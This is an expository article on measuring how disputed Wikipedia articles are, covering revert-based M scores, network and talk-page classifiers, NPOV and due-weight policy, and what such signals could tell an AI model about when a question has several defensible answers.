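# Wikipedia edit wars as a signal for when an AI assistant should present several views

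## What a contested question is and how Wikipedia records disagreement

In an edit war, Wikipedia editors repeatedly undo one another's changes to an article. Wikipedia keeps the past versions of each article public, and since 2007 researchers have used them to compute controversy scores, which measure how disputed an article is. They built the scores to study how editors quarrel, but the scores might also help an AI assistant decide whether to give one answer or several.

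An AI assistant needs some way to tell moral disputes, settled factual questions and territorial disputes apart before it answers. If a user asks whether abortion should be legal, an assistant that gives only one answer takes a side in a moral dispute. Studies have shown that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism, so presenting two sides of that question is misleading. A user who asks who owns the Liancourt Rocks, islets that South Korea administers and Japan claims, may want to know who runs them today or what case each country makes.

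### Who disagrees

A question is contested when sizeable groups of people, or reliable sources, give conflicting answers. It matters a great deal which people or sources disagree.

*Editor disagreement* is conflict among the people who edit a Wikipedia article. According to Wikipedia's list of its edit wars, editors fought from December 2003 to March 2005 over whether to call a Polish city Gdańsk or Danzig, its German name. Eighty editors then cast 657 votes in two weeks, and a clear majority chose the Polish name for the modern city. *Public disagreement* is conflict of opinion in a stated population, such as US adults. For example, many people believe the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and many others reject it. *Expert disagreement* is conflict among specialists or reliable sources after they have weighed the evidence. Physicists, for example, agree on the predictions of quantum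 mechanics but disagree about what the theory implies about the world.

Public, expert and editor disagreement can each occur without the others. The public dispute about MMR continues even though research has settled the question. Physicists disagree about the interpretation of quantum mechanics, but few people outside physics hold any view about it. In the Gdańsk case, editors argued about which name to use in an encyclopedia, though nobody doubted the city's current official name. An edit history is direct evidence only of disagreement among editors, so inferring public or expert disagreement from it requires a separate reason to think that they occur together.

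### One answer, a false rival, or several defensible answers

The same problem arose with search engines before AI assistants. *Navigating Controversy as a Complex Search Task* (Dori-Hacohen, Yom-Tov and Allan, 2015) sorts users' questions by the number of answers available. Some questions have a single correct answer, which the search engine can provide. Others have a correct answer and an incorrect one that is common on the web, and the paper gives the MMR vaccine as an example. The last group has several defensible answers, and people choose among them by moral judgement. The paper puts abortion and same-sex marriage in this group, along with many religious and political questions.

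A detector is any method that labels an article, page or question as contested or not. It can easily miss the difference between the MMR vaccine and abortion, because large groups of people disagree about both. If the assistant treats them alike, it will either take a side on abortion or present a refuted claim about a vaccine as a serious position, an error called false balance. So the assistant needs more than the label "contested" to decide how to answer.

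Dori-Hacohen and colleagues point out that a search engine that deliberately shows every stance might present pro-anorexia opinions beside treatments for anorexia and so nudge some users towards harm. But a search engine that shows everything without comment lets quack cures circulate unchallenged. The user's wording adds to the difficulty, because a search for the advantages of the MMR vaccine and a search for its dangers returned completely different results.

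Their sorting applies to questions, while Wikipedia's records apply to whole articles. An article on the Liancourt Rocks can cover both which country administers them, a question with one answer, and which country has the better title to them, a question without one. The sorting also requires someone to decide what is correct. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues concede that a user in Israel and a user in Iran may each regard as fact what the other regards as false. They also concede that research on health searches has used Western medicine as its standard, which some users in China would not accept.

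The three researchers use a working definition in which controversial topics are those that cause strong disagreement among large groups of people. They report that they found it very hard to get annotators, the people who label examples for a study, to agree on what is controversial, and that other teams had the same trouble. They give no figure for the agreement. One difficulty is that strong feeling is a poor guide, since film reviews are full of it but seldom concern a controversy. Another is scale. A quarrel over a contestant on the television show *American Idol* matters far less than the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but a user who searches for that contestant may well want to know about the quarrel. The researchers suggest breaking controversy into parts that are easier to define, such as bias, dispute, truth value and intensity of emotion, and admit that each part covers only some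 of it.

This weakness affects every detector that researchers test against human labels. When annotators disagree, any output will be wrong according to some of them, and the detector's measured accuracy depends partly on whom the researchers asked.

### The traces that a dispute leaves on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and the software saves each change as a new version. An article's history page lists these versions with the time, the editor and an optional edit summary, where the editor can explain the change.

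A revert is an edit that undoes someone's work by restoring an earlier version of an article. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, undoing part of another editor's work also counts, whether the editor uses a button or retypes the old wording. A computer can find complete restorations by comparing versions, and editors often say in their edit summaries that they are reverting. Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011), in *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, searched for both signs in 40 articles. In the article on global warming, they found 4,103 reverts by both methods, another 930 only by comparing versions and 328 only from the summaries. Partial reverts made by hand are harder to detect, and a count based on identical versions misses them.

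Wikipedia encourages people to make bold changes and, if someone reverts a change, to discuss it with that person. An edit war begins when editors repeatedly revert each other. Most editors who revert a change are not edit warring. The policy exempts reverts of obvious vandalism, of edits that banned users make in defiance of a ban, and of badly sourced contentious claims about living people. An editor who keeps restoring a version of an article is still edit warring even if that version is correct.

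The best-known limit is the three-revert rule, which allows an editor at most three reverts on a single page within 24 hours. Reverts of different passages count towards the same total, as do reverts from different accounts belonging to one person. Administrators, who are editors with extra powers, usually block a first offender for 24 hours. A fourth revert just outside the 24-hour window usually counts as edit warring too. Some pages have a one-revert rule, and administrators can also forbid particular editors to revert at all. Editors who obey these rules take the argument elsewhere, so researchers may find few reverts on a bitterly disputed article under a strict rule.

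Editors carry on much of the argument on the talk page, a discussion page attached to each article. Sumi and colleagues write that a human reader would look there for requests for cleanup, swearing, name-calling, and length, since the talk page of a disputed article can grow to many times the length of the article. The talk page's advantage over a list of reverts is that editors usually explain what they are fighting about. But they write in free prose and in their own language, which makes the discussion difficult to process by computer.

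Editors can also place a dispute tag on an article to notify readers that its content or neutrality is in dispute. Early researchers counted these tags and treated them as the ground truth for testing their scores. A tag shows that at least one participant saw a dispute, but it may show little more. On Wikipedia's NPOV dispute page, editors have written that anyone whose sole contribution to an article is to repeatedly add or remove the tag is probably abusing it. They also attribute most neutrality disputes to one party's mistaken belief that a statement must be neutral because it is a fact. Tags also miss some disputes. Sumi and colleagues found significant edit wars in the articles on Gdańsk and euthanasia, which editors had not tagged. Tags also vary in seriousness, from complaints about missing references to direct challenges to the facts, so researchers have to decide which ones to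 count for each language.

When a dispute escalates, administrators can protect the page, which restricts who may edit it. According to a draft for The Signpost, a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors, one administrator limited editing of the article on the Gaza genocide to experienced accounts in January 2024, a week after it first appeared, and another limited it to administrators in October 2025.

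Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors that rules on serious conduct disputes, can designate a whole topic, rather than a single page, as "contentious", which lets administrators impose restrictions more freely there. At the end of 2025 there were about two dozen contentious topics. They included abortion, climate change, gun control and the Arab–Israeli conflict, but also article titles and capitalisation, the summary boxes at the top of articles, and Yasuke, an African man who served a Japanese warlord in the sixteenth century. The Committee designates a topic because it has attracted persistent disruptive editing, and not every controversial topic has the designation. An assistant that used the list as a guide would correctly identify many contested questions, but it would also treat capitalisation as a deeply divisive subject.

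English Wikipedia's editors keep a separate list of controversial issues, which is closer to what an assistant needs. But Taha Yasseri, who co-wrote *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, cautioned in a piece for the Oxford Internet Institute that nobody can guarantee such lists are complete and that only the biggest language editions have them.

Reverts and talk-page arguments are part of a dispute, while tags, page protection and list entries are added only when someone notices the dispute and decides to act.

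### Neutral point of view and due weight

Editors conduct these disputes under the neutral point of view policy, the first policy that English Wikipedia adopted, in February 2001 (Risker, 2026, *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*). *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mainly by Wikimedia Foundation staff, quotes the policy's central requirement. Articles must include every significant view that reliable sources have published on the topic and represent those views "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias."

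Wikipedia's neutrality requirement has two parts. First, editors should not present opinions as facts or facts as opinions. Writing that scientists "believe" the Earth is round would break the policy. Second, editors should give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, a rule called due weight. The view of a tiny minority usually gets no space outside an article about that view. The article on the Earth therefore leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth, while a separate article can cover the idea and its history at length.

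Under the policy, support among the general public or Wikipedia's editors does not count towards due weight. A belief that millions hold but almost no reliable source supports gets little space, however many editors try to insert it. Due weight most closely reflects disagreement among experts, while a revert count measures disagreement among editors. Neither was designed to measure public opinion. An assistant can get opposite impressions of how contested a topic is from the finished article and from its edit history.

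Johnson and colleagues stress that editors should describe a controversy, not resolve it or settle on a middle position. They add that a source can be biased and still reliable. For example, a government's statement is good evidence of that government's position. Proportion is hard to judge during an ongoing controversy because sources conflict, circumstances change and editors disagree about which sources to use.

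In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, objected on the Gaza article's talk page that the article asserted genocide in Wikipedia's own voice although the claim was highly contested. According to the draft for The Signpost, another editor replied by asking why partisan governments and commentators should weigh as much as the United Nations and human rights scholars. Wales answered that neutrality required it, since major governments were among those debating the issue. Both knew that people disagreed, but they differed over whose disagreement the article had to reflect. An assistant that answers a question about the same events also has to decide whose disagreement to reflect.

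Wikipedia also has no single neutrality policy. It has more than 300 language editions, each with its own editors and rules, and Johnson and colleagues found a neutrality policy page in 126 of them. In June 2026 a working group proposed a short common standard for editions that lack the people or time to write their own, and invited comments until 15 July. Risker explains that English Wikipedia would not need to change its policy, which already contained everything in the proposal. One editor responded that consensus often comes down to a vote, and that such votes could still end differently across editions under a global text.

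### Why researchers chose Wikipedia

People argue about abortion and national borders in many forums, but few of those arguments leave as complete a public record as the ones on Wikipedia. Anyone can download a copy of Wikipedia with its edit histories, and hundreds of thousands of volunteers contribute to it each month. Sumi and colleagues used a November 2009 copy of the English edition, which had about 3 million articles, and estimated that some 24,000 of them, less than 1%, were controversial. Earlier work had made Wikipedia look far more contentious because it sampled heavily edited or heavily viewed articles, where about 12% of discussion dealt with reverts and vandalism.

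Contested articles are so rare that a researcher cannot find them all by reading. Sumi and colleagues needed an automatic method and wanted it to work in any language, since their tests covered Czech, English, Hungarian, Persian and Spanish. That ruled out talk pages and made tags awkward to use. A computer can detect reverts the same way in every edition, so they built their controversy score, the M score, from the history page alone.

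The choice has a drawback, because an edit is easy to misread out of context. Johnson and colleagues give the example of an editor who deletes a passage about a major controversy, which looks like an attempt to hide something. But the talk page or the administrators' logs may show that the editor was moving the passage to its own article, or that the person who wrote it was banned from the topic.

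## Scoring how disputed an article is from its edit history

The simplest controversy score is the number of reverts in an article's history, but articles on famous subjects collect many reverts without much dispute. Sumi and colleagues picked 20 articles because they were controversial and 20 because they were peaceful. Among the peaceful articles, Elvis Presley had 1,992 reverts, Benjamin Franklin 1,789 and the tiger 1,333. Two of the controversial articles had fewer, with 1,127 for the Liancourt Rocks and 1,112 for gun politics. No cut-off on this count would separate the two groups.

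Counting reverts fails to measure how disputed an article is because editors also use reverts to repair vandalism. A useful score has to distinguish a patroller's reverts of vandalism in the Franklin article from those of two editors who disagree about gun control.

### How the M score works

To find reverts, a program computes a hash for every version of an article. A hash is a short code computed from the whole text, so versions with the same text have the same hash. *A practical approach to language complexity* (2012) explains that the program marks a new version as a revert when its hash matches that of an earlier version. Suppose Ana writes a version, Ben changes it and Ana restores hers. The program records that Ana reverted Ben. If Ben then restores his version, it records that Ben reverted Ana. Ana and Ben now have a mutual revert, meaning each has reverted the other on the same article.

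The M score uses only mutual reverts, where two editors have each undone the other's changes. A vandal often makes one change and never returns after someone undoes it, so that revert is not mutual. Sumi and colleagues compared the Franklin article with a highly disputed one about the analogy between Israel and apartheid. Ignoring one-way reverts removed many of the reverts in the Franklin article but few in the disputed one.

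Some vandals do fight back, so the score also weights each pair of editors by experience. The weight is the smaller of the two editors' edit counts on that article. If a patroller with 500 edits and a vandal with 3 revert each other, the pair adds only 3, while two regular editors with 80 and 120 edits add 80. Administrators usually block vandals before they can build up a large count. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (2013) justifies the weighting on the grounds that a conflict between two experienced editors is better evidence of controversy than one involving a newcomer.

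Two more steps complete the score. The program drops the pair with the largest weight, so that a personal feud between two editors does not make the whole article look controversial. It then multiplies the sum of the remaining weights by the number of editors who have taken part in any mutual revert, because a war with more participants is a larger war. The formula is:

M = E × Σ min(N_d, N_r)

Here N_d is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the article, N_r is the number the reverting editor has made, and E is the number of mutually reverting editors. The sum covers every mutually reverting pair except the top one.

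In an invented article, editors A, B, C and D have made 120, 80, 40 and 3 edits. A has mutual reverts with B, C and D, and B has one with C. The weights are 80 for A and B, 40 for A and C, 40 for B and C, and 3 for A and D. Without the top pair, the sum is 40 + 40 + 3 = 83. Four editors took part, so M = 83 × 4 = 332.

In an invented example of a vandalised article, a patroller with hundreds of edits has mutual reverts with three vandals, who have made 2, 3 and 4 edits. The pairs' weights are 2, 3 and 4. Without the top pair, the sum is 5, and with four editors M = 5 × 4 = 20. The disputed article has four mutually reverting pairs and the vandalised one has three, so a plain count of pairs would hardly separate them, but the disputed article's M score is more than 16 times as high.

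If only two editors fight over an article, M is zero however long they continue, because the program drops the only pair. Once a pair has a mutual revert, their further reverts add no new term to the sum. They raise the score only by increasing each editor's edit count.

M also almost never falls. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, note only small drops when the top pair of editors changes. An article therefore keeps its score after its editors have settled their differences. This is a serious limitation for an assistant, because a long edit history can also be a sign of balance. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that articles tend to become more moderate in tone as they receive more edits. Slanted articles attract editors with opposing views, and the most biased contributors drop out.

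Yasseri and colleagues measured how M grew from one edit to the next to detect current conflict. In some articles M rose quickly and then levelled off as editors reached a consensus. In others the fighting stopped and later resumed. The researchers studied 44 articles about well-defined concepts and facts, where outside events should matter little, and found that about 1,300 edits separated one period of fighting from the next. In a third group M kept rising and editors never reached even a temporary consensus. Nearly all the articles with M above a million followed this pattern. An assistant could judge whether editors still disagree better from the recent growth of M than from its total.

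The score is also a poor measure of how many people disagree. Yasseri and colleagues calculated how much of M came from the five most active pairs of opponents, and in many articles it was more than half. The pairs' share fell below half only in articles with an M above 1,000 and more than 10,000 edits. An article can therefore get a fairly high score because of about ten determined people, far fewer than the sizeable groups whose disagreement makes a question contested.

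### How well the score matches human judgement

Sumi and colleagues tested the score by taking samples of 30 English articles at different levels of M and judging by hand whether each article was controversial.

| M score | Share of the sample that was controversial | English articles with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 44,037 |
| 320 | 53% | 20,763 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 11,732 |
| 5,600 | 97% | 4,314 |
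| 31,000 | 97% | 1,368 |

The share rises with the score, as it should. But with samples of 30, the percentages are rough, and a result of 60% is compatible with a true share from about 42% to 75%.

The researchers chose a cut-off of 1,000 and estimated that about 9,000 of the 11,732 articles above it were controversial, a precision of about 77%. They also estimated that about 24,000 articles scoring above 50 were controversial, so those scoring above 1,000 include fewer than four in ten of them. Lowering the cut-off to 50 would include them all, but almost half of the flagged articles would be uncontroversial. The estimate that less than 1% of English articles are controversial is also based on the 24,000, so it excludes any contested subject whose article scored below 50.

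In another test, Sumi and colleagues took the 30 articles that each method ranked highest in each of their five language editions, and checked how many were controversial. M had an average precision of 95%, compared with 89% for counts of dispute tags, 85% for counts of reverts and 61% for counts of edits. A plain count of mutual reverts reached 92%, so most of M's improvement over ordinary reverts came from requiring that both editors revert. Weighting by experience lowered precision to 87%. Multiplying by the number of editors then raised it to 94%, and dropping the top pair raised it to 95%.

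M's advantage over tag counts came from the smaller editions. In English, all 30 of the articles with the most tags were controversial, compared with 28 of the 30 with the highest M scores. In Hungarian, all 30 of the articles with the highest M scores were controversial, compared with 24 of the 30 with the most tags and 4 of the 30 with the most edits. Taha Yasseri told the Oxford Internet Institute that M had also identified every article that editors had flagged, along with unflagged articles whose histories showed real disputes.

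The top-30 test is easy because even the 30th English article had an M score of more than 1.6 million. A method can identify the most bitterly disputed of 3 million articles and still do badly on ordinary disputes. The researchers had also refined the formula by checking very high and very low scores by hand, so the test was not fully independent. They wrote that much work was still needed on lower scores.

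### Other ways to detect a dispute

Other researchers used different evidence from the same histories. Aniket Kittur and colleagues published one of the earliest methods in 2007. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, used 30 statistics about an article and its talk page, such as the number of revisions and links, to predict how many dispute tags the article had received. *Identifying controversial articles in Wikipedia* (Sepehri Rad and Barbosa, 2012) lists the seven most useful statistics. Four describe the talk page's revisions, minor edits, number of editors and revisions by anonymous users. The other three describe the article's own revisions, editors and anonymous revisions.

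Using talk pages makes the method less suitable for other languages. Yasseri and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.54 between talk page length and M in English. Hungarian editors generally reverted each other without discussing it, so a quiet Hungarian talk page is little evidence that an article is undisputed.

Vuong, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *On Ranking Controversies in Wikipedia*, measured disputes by the words that editors deleted from each other's work. Their basic model divides the number of these deleted words by the number of words the editors wrote. Their two "Controversy Rank" models also account for who is involved. They treat a dispute as more serious if it is between peaceful editors on a controversial article, or between combative editors on a peaceful one. Since the scores of editors and articles depend on each other, a program updates them in turn until they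 stop changing. In their tests on 19,456 articles, these two models identified controversial articles better than the basic one.

Sumi and colleagues showed that counting deleted words can mistake the repair of vandalism for a dispute. Vuong and colleagues had reported significant disputes between two pairs of users on the article "Podcast". In one pair, an anonymous user had edited the article only once, pasting in copies of its text until it was 20 times as long. The other user undid the damage, which counted as deleting an enormous amount of a rival's writing. The second pair also included a vandal who had edited the article only once.

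A single act of vandalism can hide real disputes in a count of deleted words, because those disputes are often about a few words. If a vandal makes a 1,000-word article 20 times as long, the editor who repairs it deletes 19,000 words in one edit. Two editors fighting over a 20-word sentence would have to delete it 950 times to reach the same total.

Brandes, Kenis and colleagues, in *Network Analysis of Collaboration Structure in Wikipedia*, represented an article's editors as a network of who interacts with whom and used it to calculate bipolarity. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the editors form two camps and revert or delete only the other camp's work. Controversial articles had higher scores on average than featured articles, which Wikipedia's editors have reviewed and rated as its best. But the scores varied so much within each group that they were of little use for classifying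 a single article.

The two invented articles show one reason. On the vandalised article, the patroller and the three vandals form two perfect camps, because the patroller opposes each vandal and the vandals leave one another alone. On the disputed article, A, B and C have all reverted each other, so any split into two camps leaves some hostility within a camp. Bipolarity would therefore be higher for the vandalised article, although M is much higher for the disputed one.

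The structure classifier, which Sepehri Rad developed with Barbosa and two other colleagues, uses both friendly and hostile relations between editors. *Analyzing Controversy in Wikipedia* (Sepehri Rad, 2015) explains how it tells them apart. Wikipedia's editors choose administrators in public elections, so the votes show who supported or opposed whom. A program compares these votes with how the same people behaved when they edited articles together, and learns which behaviour goes with support and which with opposition. It can then label the relations among an article's editors as friendly or hostile, even if they never voted on each other.

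The labelled relations form a network, and a separate classifier uses 30 features of that network to predict whether the article is controversial. The features include the number of editors, how evenly the friendly and hostile links are spread, and the pattern of links within groups of three editors. For example, groups whose three links are all friendly and form a circle are a sign that the article is peaceful.

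Sepehri Rad checked whether the friendly and hostile labels mattered by assigning them at random while leaving the rest of each network unchanged. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.7%. It was 56.7% with only the numbers of editors and links, so the labels provided much of the useful information. With only the first tenth of each article's history, the method was still about 76% accurate.

### The 2012 comparison

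Each team had tested its method on different articles and in a different way, so nobody could tell which was best. Sepehri Rad and Barbosa tested five methods on the same 480 English articles. They took 240 at random from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. The other 240 were featured articles and articles of middling quality that had never been on the list and had no history of dispute tags.

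The researchers did not use dispute tags to decide which articles were controversial, and their sample supports that decision, since only 122 of the 240 listed articles had ever carried one. For methods that produce a score, they chose the cut-off that best balanced accuracy on the two groups. They also tested simple counts of revisions and editors. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

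| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on controversial articles | Accuracy on other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure classifier | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Kittur's statistics | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| M score | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Talk-page revisions | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Vuong's basic model | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Article revisions | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Bipolarity | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
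| Number of editors | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The M score missed 45% of the controversial articles and was only slightly more accurate overall than a count of talk-page revisions. Bipolarity was barely better than guessing. Vuong's basic model flagged 83% of the controversial articles but also 64% of the others.

These results are consistent with the 95% precision that Sumi and colleagues reported, because they examined only the highest scores, while Sepehri Rad and Barbosa asked each method to classify articles across the whole range. The 2012 paper makes this criticism itself, noting that controversial and uncontroversial articles are about equally common at lower values of M. M's low accuracy on controversial articles also fits the earlier estimate that a cut-off of 1,000 misses most of them.

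The comparison has weaknesses. Sepehri Rad and Barbosa had helped invent the winning method, and they reused the articles on which they had first tested it. They also could not test Vuong's more advanced models. Even a reduced version needed a network of 85,015 articles and 241,586 editors to score the 480 test articles, and they never obtained final scores. The basic model's result is therefore not a fair measure of the whole approach.

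The structure classifier's 84% accuracy in the test doesn't guarantee that most of its warnings would be right in ordinary use, because half the test articles were controversial, whereas fewer than one in a hundred are on Wikipedia as a whole. If the classifier had the same error rates on 10,000 articles, of which 100 were controversial, it would find 86 of those but also flag 1,683 others, so only about 5% of its warnings would be correct. The true figure would probably be higher, because most Wikipedia articles have much shorter and quieter histories than the featured articles in the test.

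Sepehri Rad and Barbosa concluded that disputes develop in ways too complex for any single measure, and that a detector should combine several kinds of evidence. In the later thesis, Sepehri Rad raised accuracy to 89% by adding statistics from the revision history to the structure classifier. Sumi and colleagues had instead argued for as few parameters as possible, ideally one, because a complex formula would be arbitrary. They also thought the main obstacle to a better measure was how few articles people were willing to label by hand.

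The comparison weakens the argument about labelling, because the structure classifier and Kittur's statistics both reached about 75% accuracy with only a tenth of the training articles, or roughly 43. But the structure classifier also needs the election records, which makes it harder to apply elsewhere. M needs only the versions of an article and the names of their editors, and anyone can check why an article has a particular score.

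*Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, Török and colleagues, 2014) cites Sepehri Rad and Barbosa's comparison as evidence that M is among the most reliable measures for very controversial articles. Two of the M score's creators co-wrote the paper. The accuracy figures do not test its claim, because Sepehri Rad and Barbosa did not grade their articles by how controversial they were. They did find that M was the only score in their test that always fell as they removed sections from an article, which is some support for using it to rank articles. For an assistant, a very high M score is good evidence that editors have fought over an article, but a low or middling score is weak evidence about whether the subject is contested.

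### Old rankings and newer detectors

The published M rankings are also out of date. Sumi and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from November 2009, and Yasseri and colleagues used one from January 2010. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ten most controversial articles on Wikipedia might surprise you*, the ranking of articles in ten languages used data from March 2010. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) lists the most contested articles from Wikipedia's first ten years, 2001 to 2011, based on about 4.7 million reverts in 13 languages.

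An assistant that relied on these rankings would have no score for the Gaza genocide, whose article dates from January 2024, or for any Covid-19 topic. It could compute new scores from Wikipedia's public edit histories. But because M almost never falls, articles that editors fought over in 2006 would keep a scoring advantage over newer ones.

Some recent studies have used simpler signals instead. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, and identifies disputed articles using Wikipedia's own list of controversial topics. The 2,056 Grokipedia entries on those topics were less similar to their Wikipedia counterparts than other entries were, with an average similarity of 0.73 compared with 0.82. The list was adequate for this comparison because the study needed a group of mostly controversial articles, not every controversial article.

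*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) uses plain revert rates. Editors of the fork, a separate copy of Russian Wikipedia, changed 33,664 of about 1.9 million articles. On the original Russian Wikipedia, those articles had almost twice the revert rate of the unchanged ones. The study treats this as a sign of a higher risk of disputes and vandalism, without separating the two. The changed articles were also unusually popular, making up 1.75% of the articles but 14.2% of page views, so their high revert rate may have the same explanation as that of the Benjamin Franklin article.

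*HelloFresh* (2024), which tests language models on recent Wikipedia edits, uses a test that can catch the partial reverts that hash matching misses. It counts an edit as accepted only if the edited paragraph stays the same through a certain number of later edits to the rest of the article. That number is two plus a tenth of the number of paragraphs, so an edit to a 40-paragraph article has to survive six later edits. But the test shows only whether an edit lasted, so it can't distinguish vandalism from a sincere edit when both fail.

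In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) detected disputes about scientific sources by following each publication's unique identifier, its DOI, through an article's edit history. They counted a dispute when at least two editors added or removed the same DOI at least three times in total within seven days. Applying this rule to 609,256 English articles created since the start of 2018 produced 193,416 possible disputes.

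When they checked 100 of these by hand, only 33 were genuine disputes. Most of the errors came from faulty records in the database they had used to track citations. They then compared the article text before and after each change and discarded every case in which the DOI had not changed. This left 10,884 disputes in 1,681 articles, and they confirmed 88 of a new sample of 100. In most of the other 12, editors had changed the citation but left no clear sign that they disagreed about it.

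## Finding the disputed claim and telling source conflict from editor conflict

A controversy score for a whole article does not identify the claims that editors dispute. When Sepehri Rad and Barbosa checked some controversial articles by hand, they found most of the fighting in a few places. In the article on Shakespeare, editors fought mainly over whether he wrote some of the works credited to him. In the article on abortion, much of the conflict was about a possible link with breast cancer. They also cite a study by Li, Datta and Sun, which found that controversy was more likely to come from particular issues within an article than from a polarising subject or a few aggressive editors.

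A user who asks when Shakespeare died needs one date, but the Shakespeare article has the same M score for that question as for who wrote the plays. The abortion article is harder to handle because it covers both a moral question, whether abortion should be legal, and a question medical research can answer, whether abortion causes breast cancer. An assistant that knows only that editors fight over the article cannot tell which question they are fighting about.

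### Scoring the links within an article

*Societal Controversies in Wikipedia Articles* (Borra, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2015) describes Contropedia, a tool that scores an article's links to other Wikipedia articles instead of the article as a whole. The researchers treat each link as marking a key concept.

The program starts by discarding edits that do not reflect a real disagreement. If one editor makes several changes in a row, it keeps only the last version. It also discards vandalism and the edits that repair it, which it recognises by any of four signs:

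- The summary of a revert contains the word "vandal".
- A known anti-vandalism bot made the revert.
- Someone reverted an unregistered user within 60 seconds.
- Wikipedia's automatic summary indicates that an editor blanked the page or replaced its content with unrelated text.

The program then compares each version with the next to find the sentences that changed. It ignores edits that only add text, because adding a fact need not mean disagreeing with anyone. It also ignores the addition or removal of whole sections, which usually happens when an editor renames one. The remaining edits all delete something from a sentence, and often replace it. Each changed sentence is worth one point, which the program divides equally among the links in that sentence. The score of a link W is:

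c(W) = Σ 1 / w(S)

The sum covers every remaining edit to a sentence S that contains the link, and w(S) is the number of links in that sentence.

Borra and colleagues illustrate this with two edits to the article on global warming in November 2007. One editor changed the number of climate scientists who disagreed with the UN's climate panel from "a few" to a "small minority". The sentence had one link, to a list of scientists who opposed the mainstream view, so that link received 1 point. The next day another editor rewrote the sentence to add that the panel's conclusions represented the scientific consensus. The new sentence linked to both the list and the article on scientific consensus, so each received half a point. The list then had 1.5 points and the article on scientific consensus had 0.5.

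The tool also shows where and when editors made the changes. Over the article's history, 111 editors made 224 changes to sentences containing the link to the list, 212 of them in the introduction. In the article on the Fukushima nuclear disaster, editors first argued about radiation measurements and the comparison with Chernobyl, and two years later about health effects. A link's total score can only rise, so an assistant would need these dates to tell a current dispute from an old one.

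Borra and colleagues report that social researchers found the tool valuable in case studies, but did not test its accuracy. The scoring rule has weaknesses. A copy-editor who deletes a redundant word adds as many points as an editor who reverses the meaning of the sentence, even if nobody objects to either change. A link also gains points when an editor changes a different part of its sentence, and a disputed claim in a sentence without links gets no score. Borra and colleagues were experimenting with counting only the part of the sentence that changed, and planned to score references, figures and other elements. Scores for references would be especially useful to an assistant because they could show when editors disagree about sources.

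Bykau, Korn and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-grained controversy detection in Wikipedia*, also searched for disputed issues within articles. Their technique analyses edits over time to separate controversies from vandalism and normal updates. Normal updates can resemble disputes, because editors may overwrite a city's population every year without disagreeing about it. The technique had higher precision and recall than the baseline methods and found previously unknown controversies.

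### Removing one section at a time

An article-level score could also locate a dispute if removing a disputed section always lowered it. A program could then search for the smallest set of sections whose removal would make the article uncontroversial. This search requires that removing part of an article never raise its score, a property Sepehri Rad and Barbosa call monotonicity.

They tested it on 50 controversial articles. For each article, they removed the sections one by one, from most to least edited, and recalculated each score after every removal. Only the M score fell every time.

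Bipolarity and Vuong's basic model failed because they are relative measures. Suppose editors wrote 10,000 words in an article and deleted 2,000 of each other's, which gives a score of 0.20 in the basic model. One long section accounts for 6,000 of the written words and 600 of the deleted ones. Removing that section would leave less conflict in the article but raise its score to 0.35 (1,400 divided by 4,000).

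The structure classifier, the most accurate method in their comparison, also failed. Its estimated probability that an article was controversial rose slightly at first and fell clearly only after the fifth removal. The researchers suggest that the shortened articles no longer resembled its training examples. They left out the classifier based on Kittur's statistics because it relies on talk pages, and they had no easy way to match comments to sections.

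The M score's success is not surprising, since it is calculated from counts of editors and edits, which normally fall when a section is removed. The test also did not check whether the section that lowered M the most was the one people would call disputed. Even if it was, a section can contain dozens of claims, so an assistant would still have to find the disputed one.

### What editors write on talk pages

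Edit histories can locate a dispute, but talk pages are better evidence of what it is about. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), a study of Wikipedia's sister project Wikidata, notes that earlier research on such projects divided conflicts into four kinds. These are, roughly, disagreement about the content (task), personal hostility (affective), disagreement about how to organise the work (process) and disagreement about the rules (normative). Any of the four can lead to reverts, but only conflict about the content is direct evidence that the subject itself is contested.

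De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *I Beg to Differ*, collected 7,425 talk-page disputes containing 99,907 comments and edit summaries. They searched English Wikipedia's edit history for edits that added dispute tags, then matched each tag to the nearest conversation involving the person who added it. They kept conversations of 5 to 50 contributions with more than one participant. Of 100 examples they checked, 88 were real disagreements. They left out longer conversations because many were flame wars, so the collection lacks some of the most heated disputes.

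One of their examples comes from the article on climate change denial in October 2010. An editor objected that the title was not neutral and moved the article to "Criticism of Climate Change". Another replied that neutrality does not require Wikipedia to make fringe claims look more credible than they are. Two editors later reverted and debated the opening sentence. One wanted the term to describe people "said to be downplaying" global warming, and the other preferred "attempts to downplay" it. They disagreed about whether Wikipedia should assert a motive in its own voice. Neither disputed the climate science in that exchange, but a count of their reverts could not have shown that.

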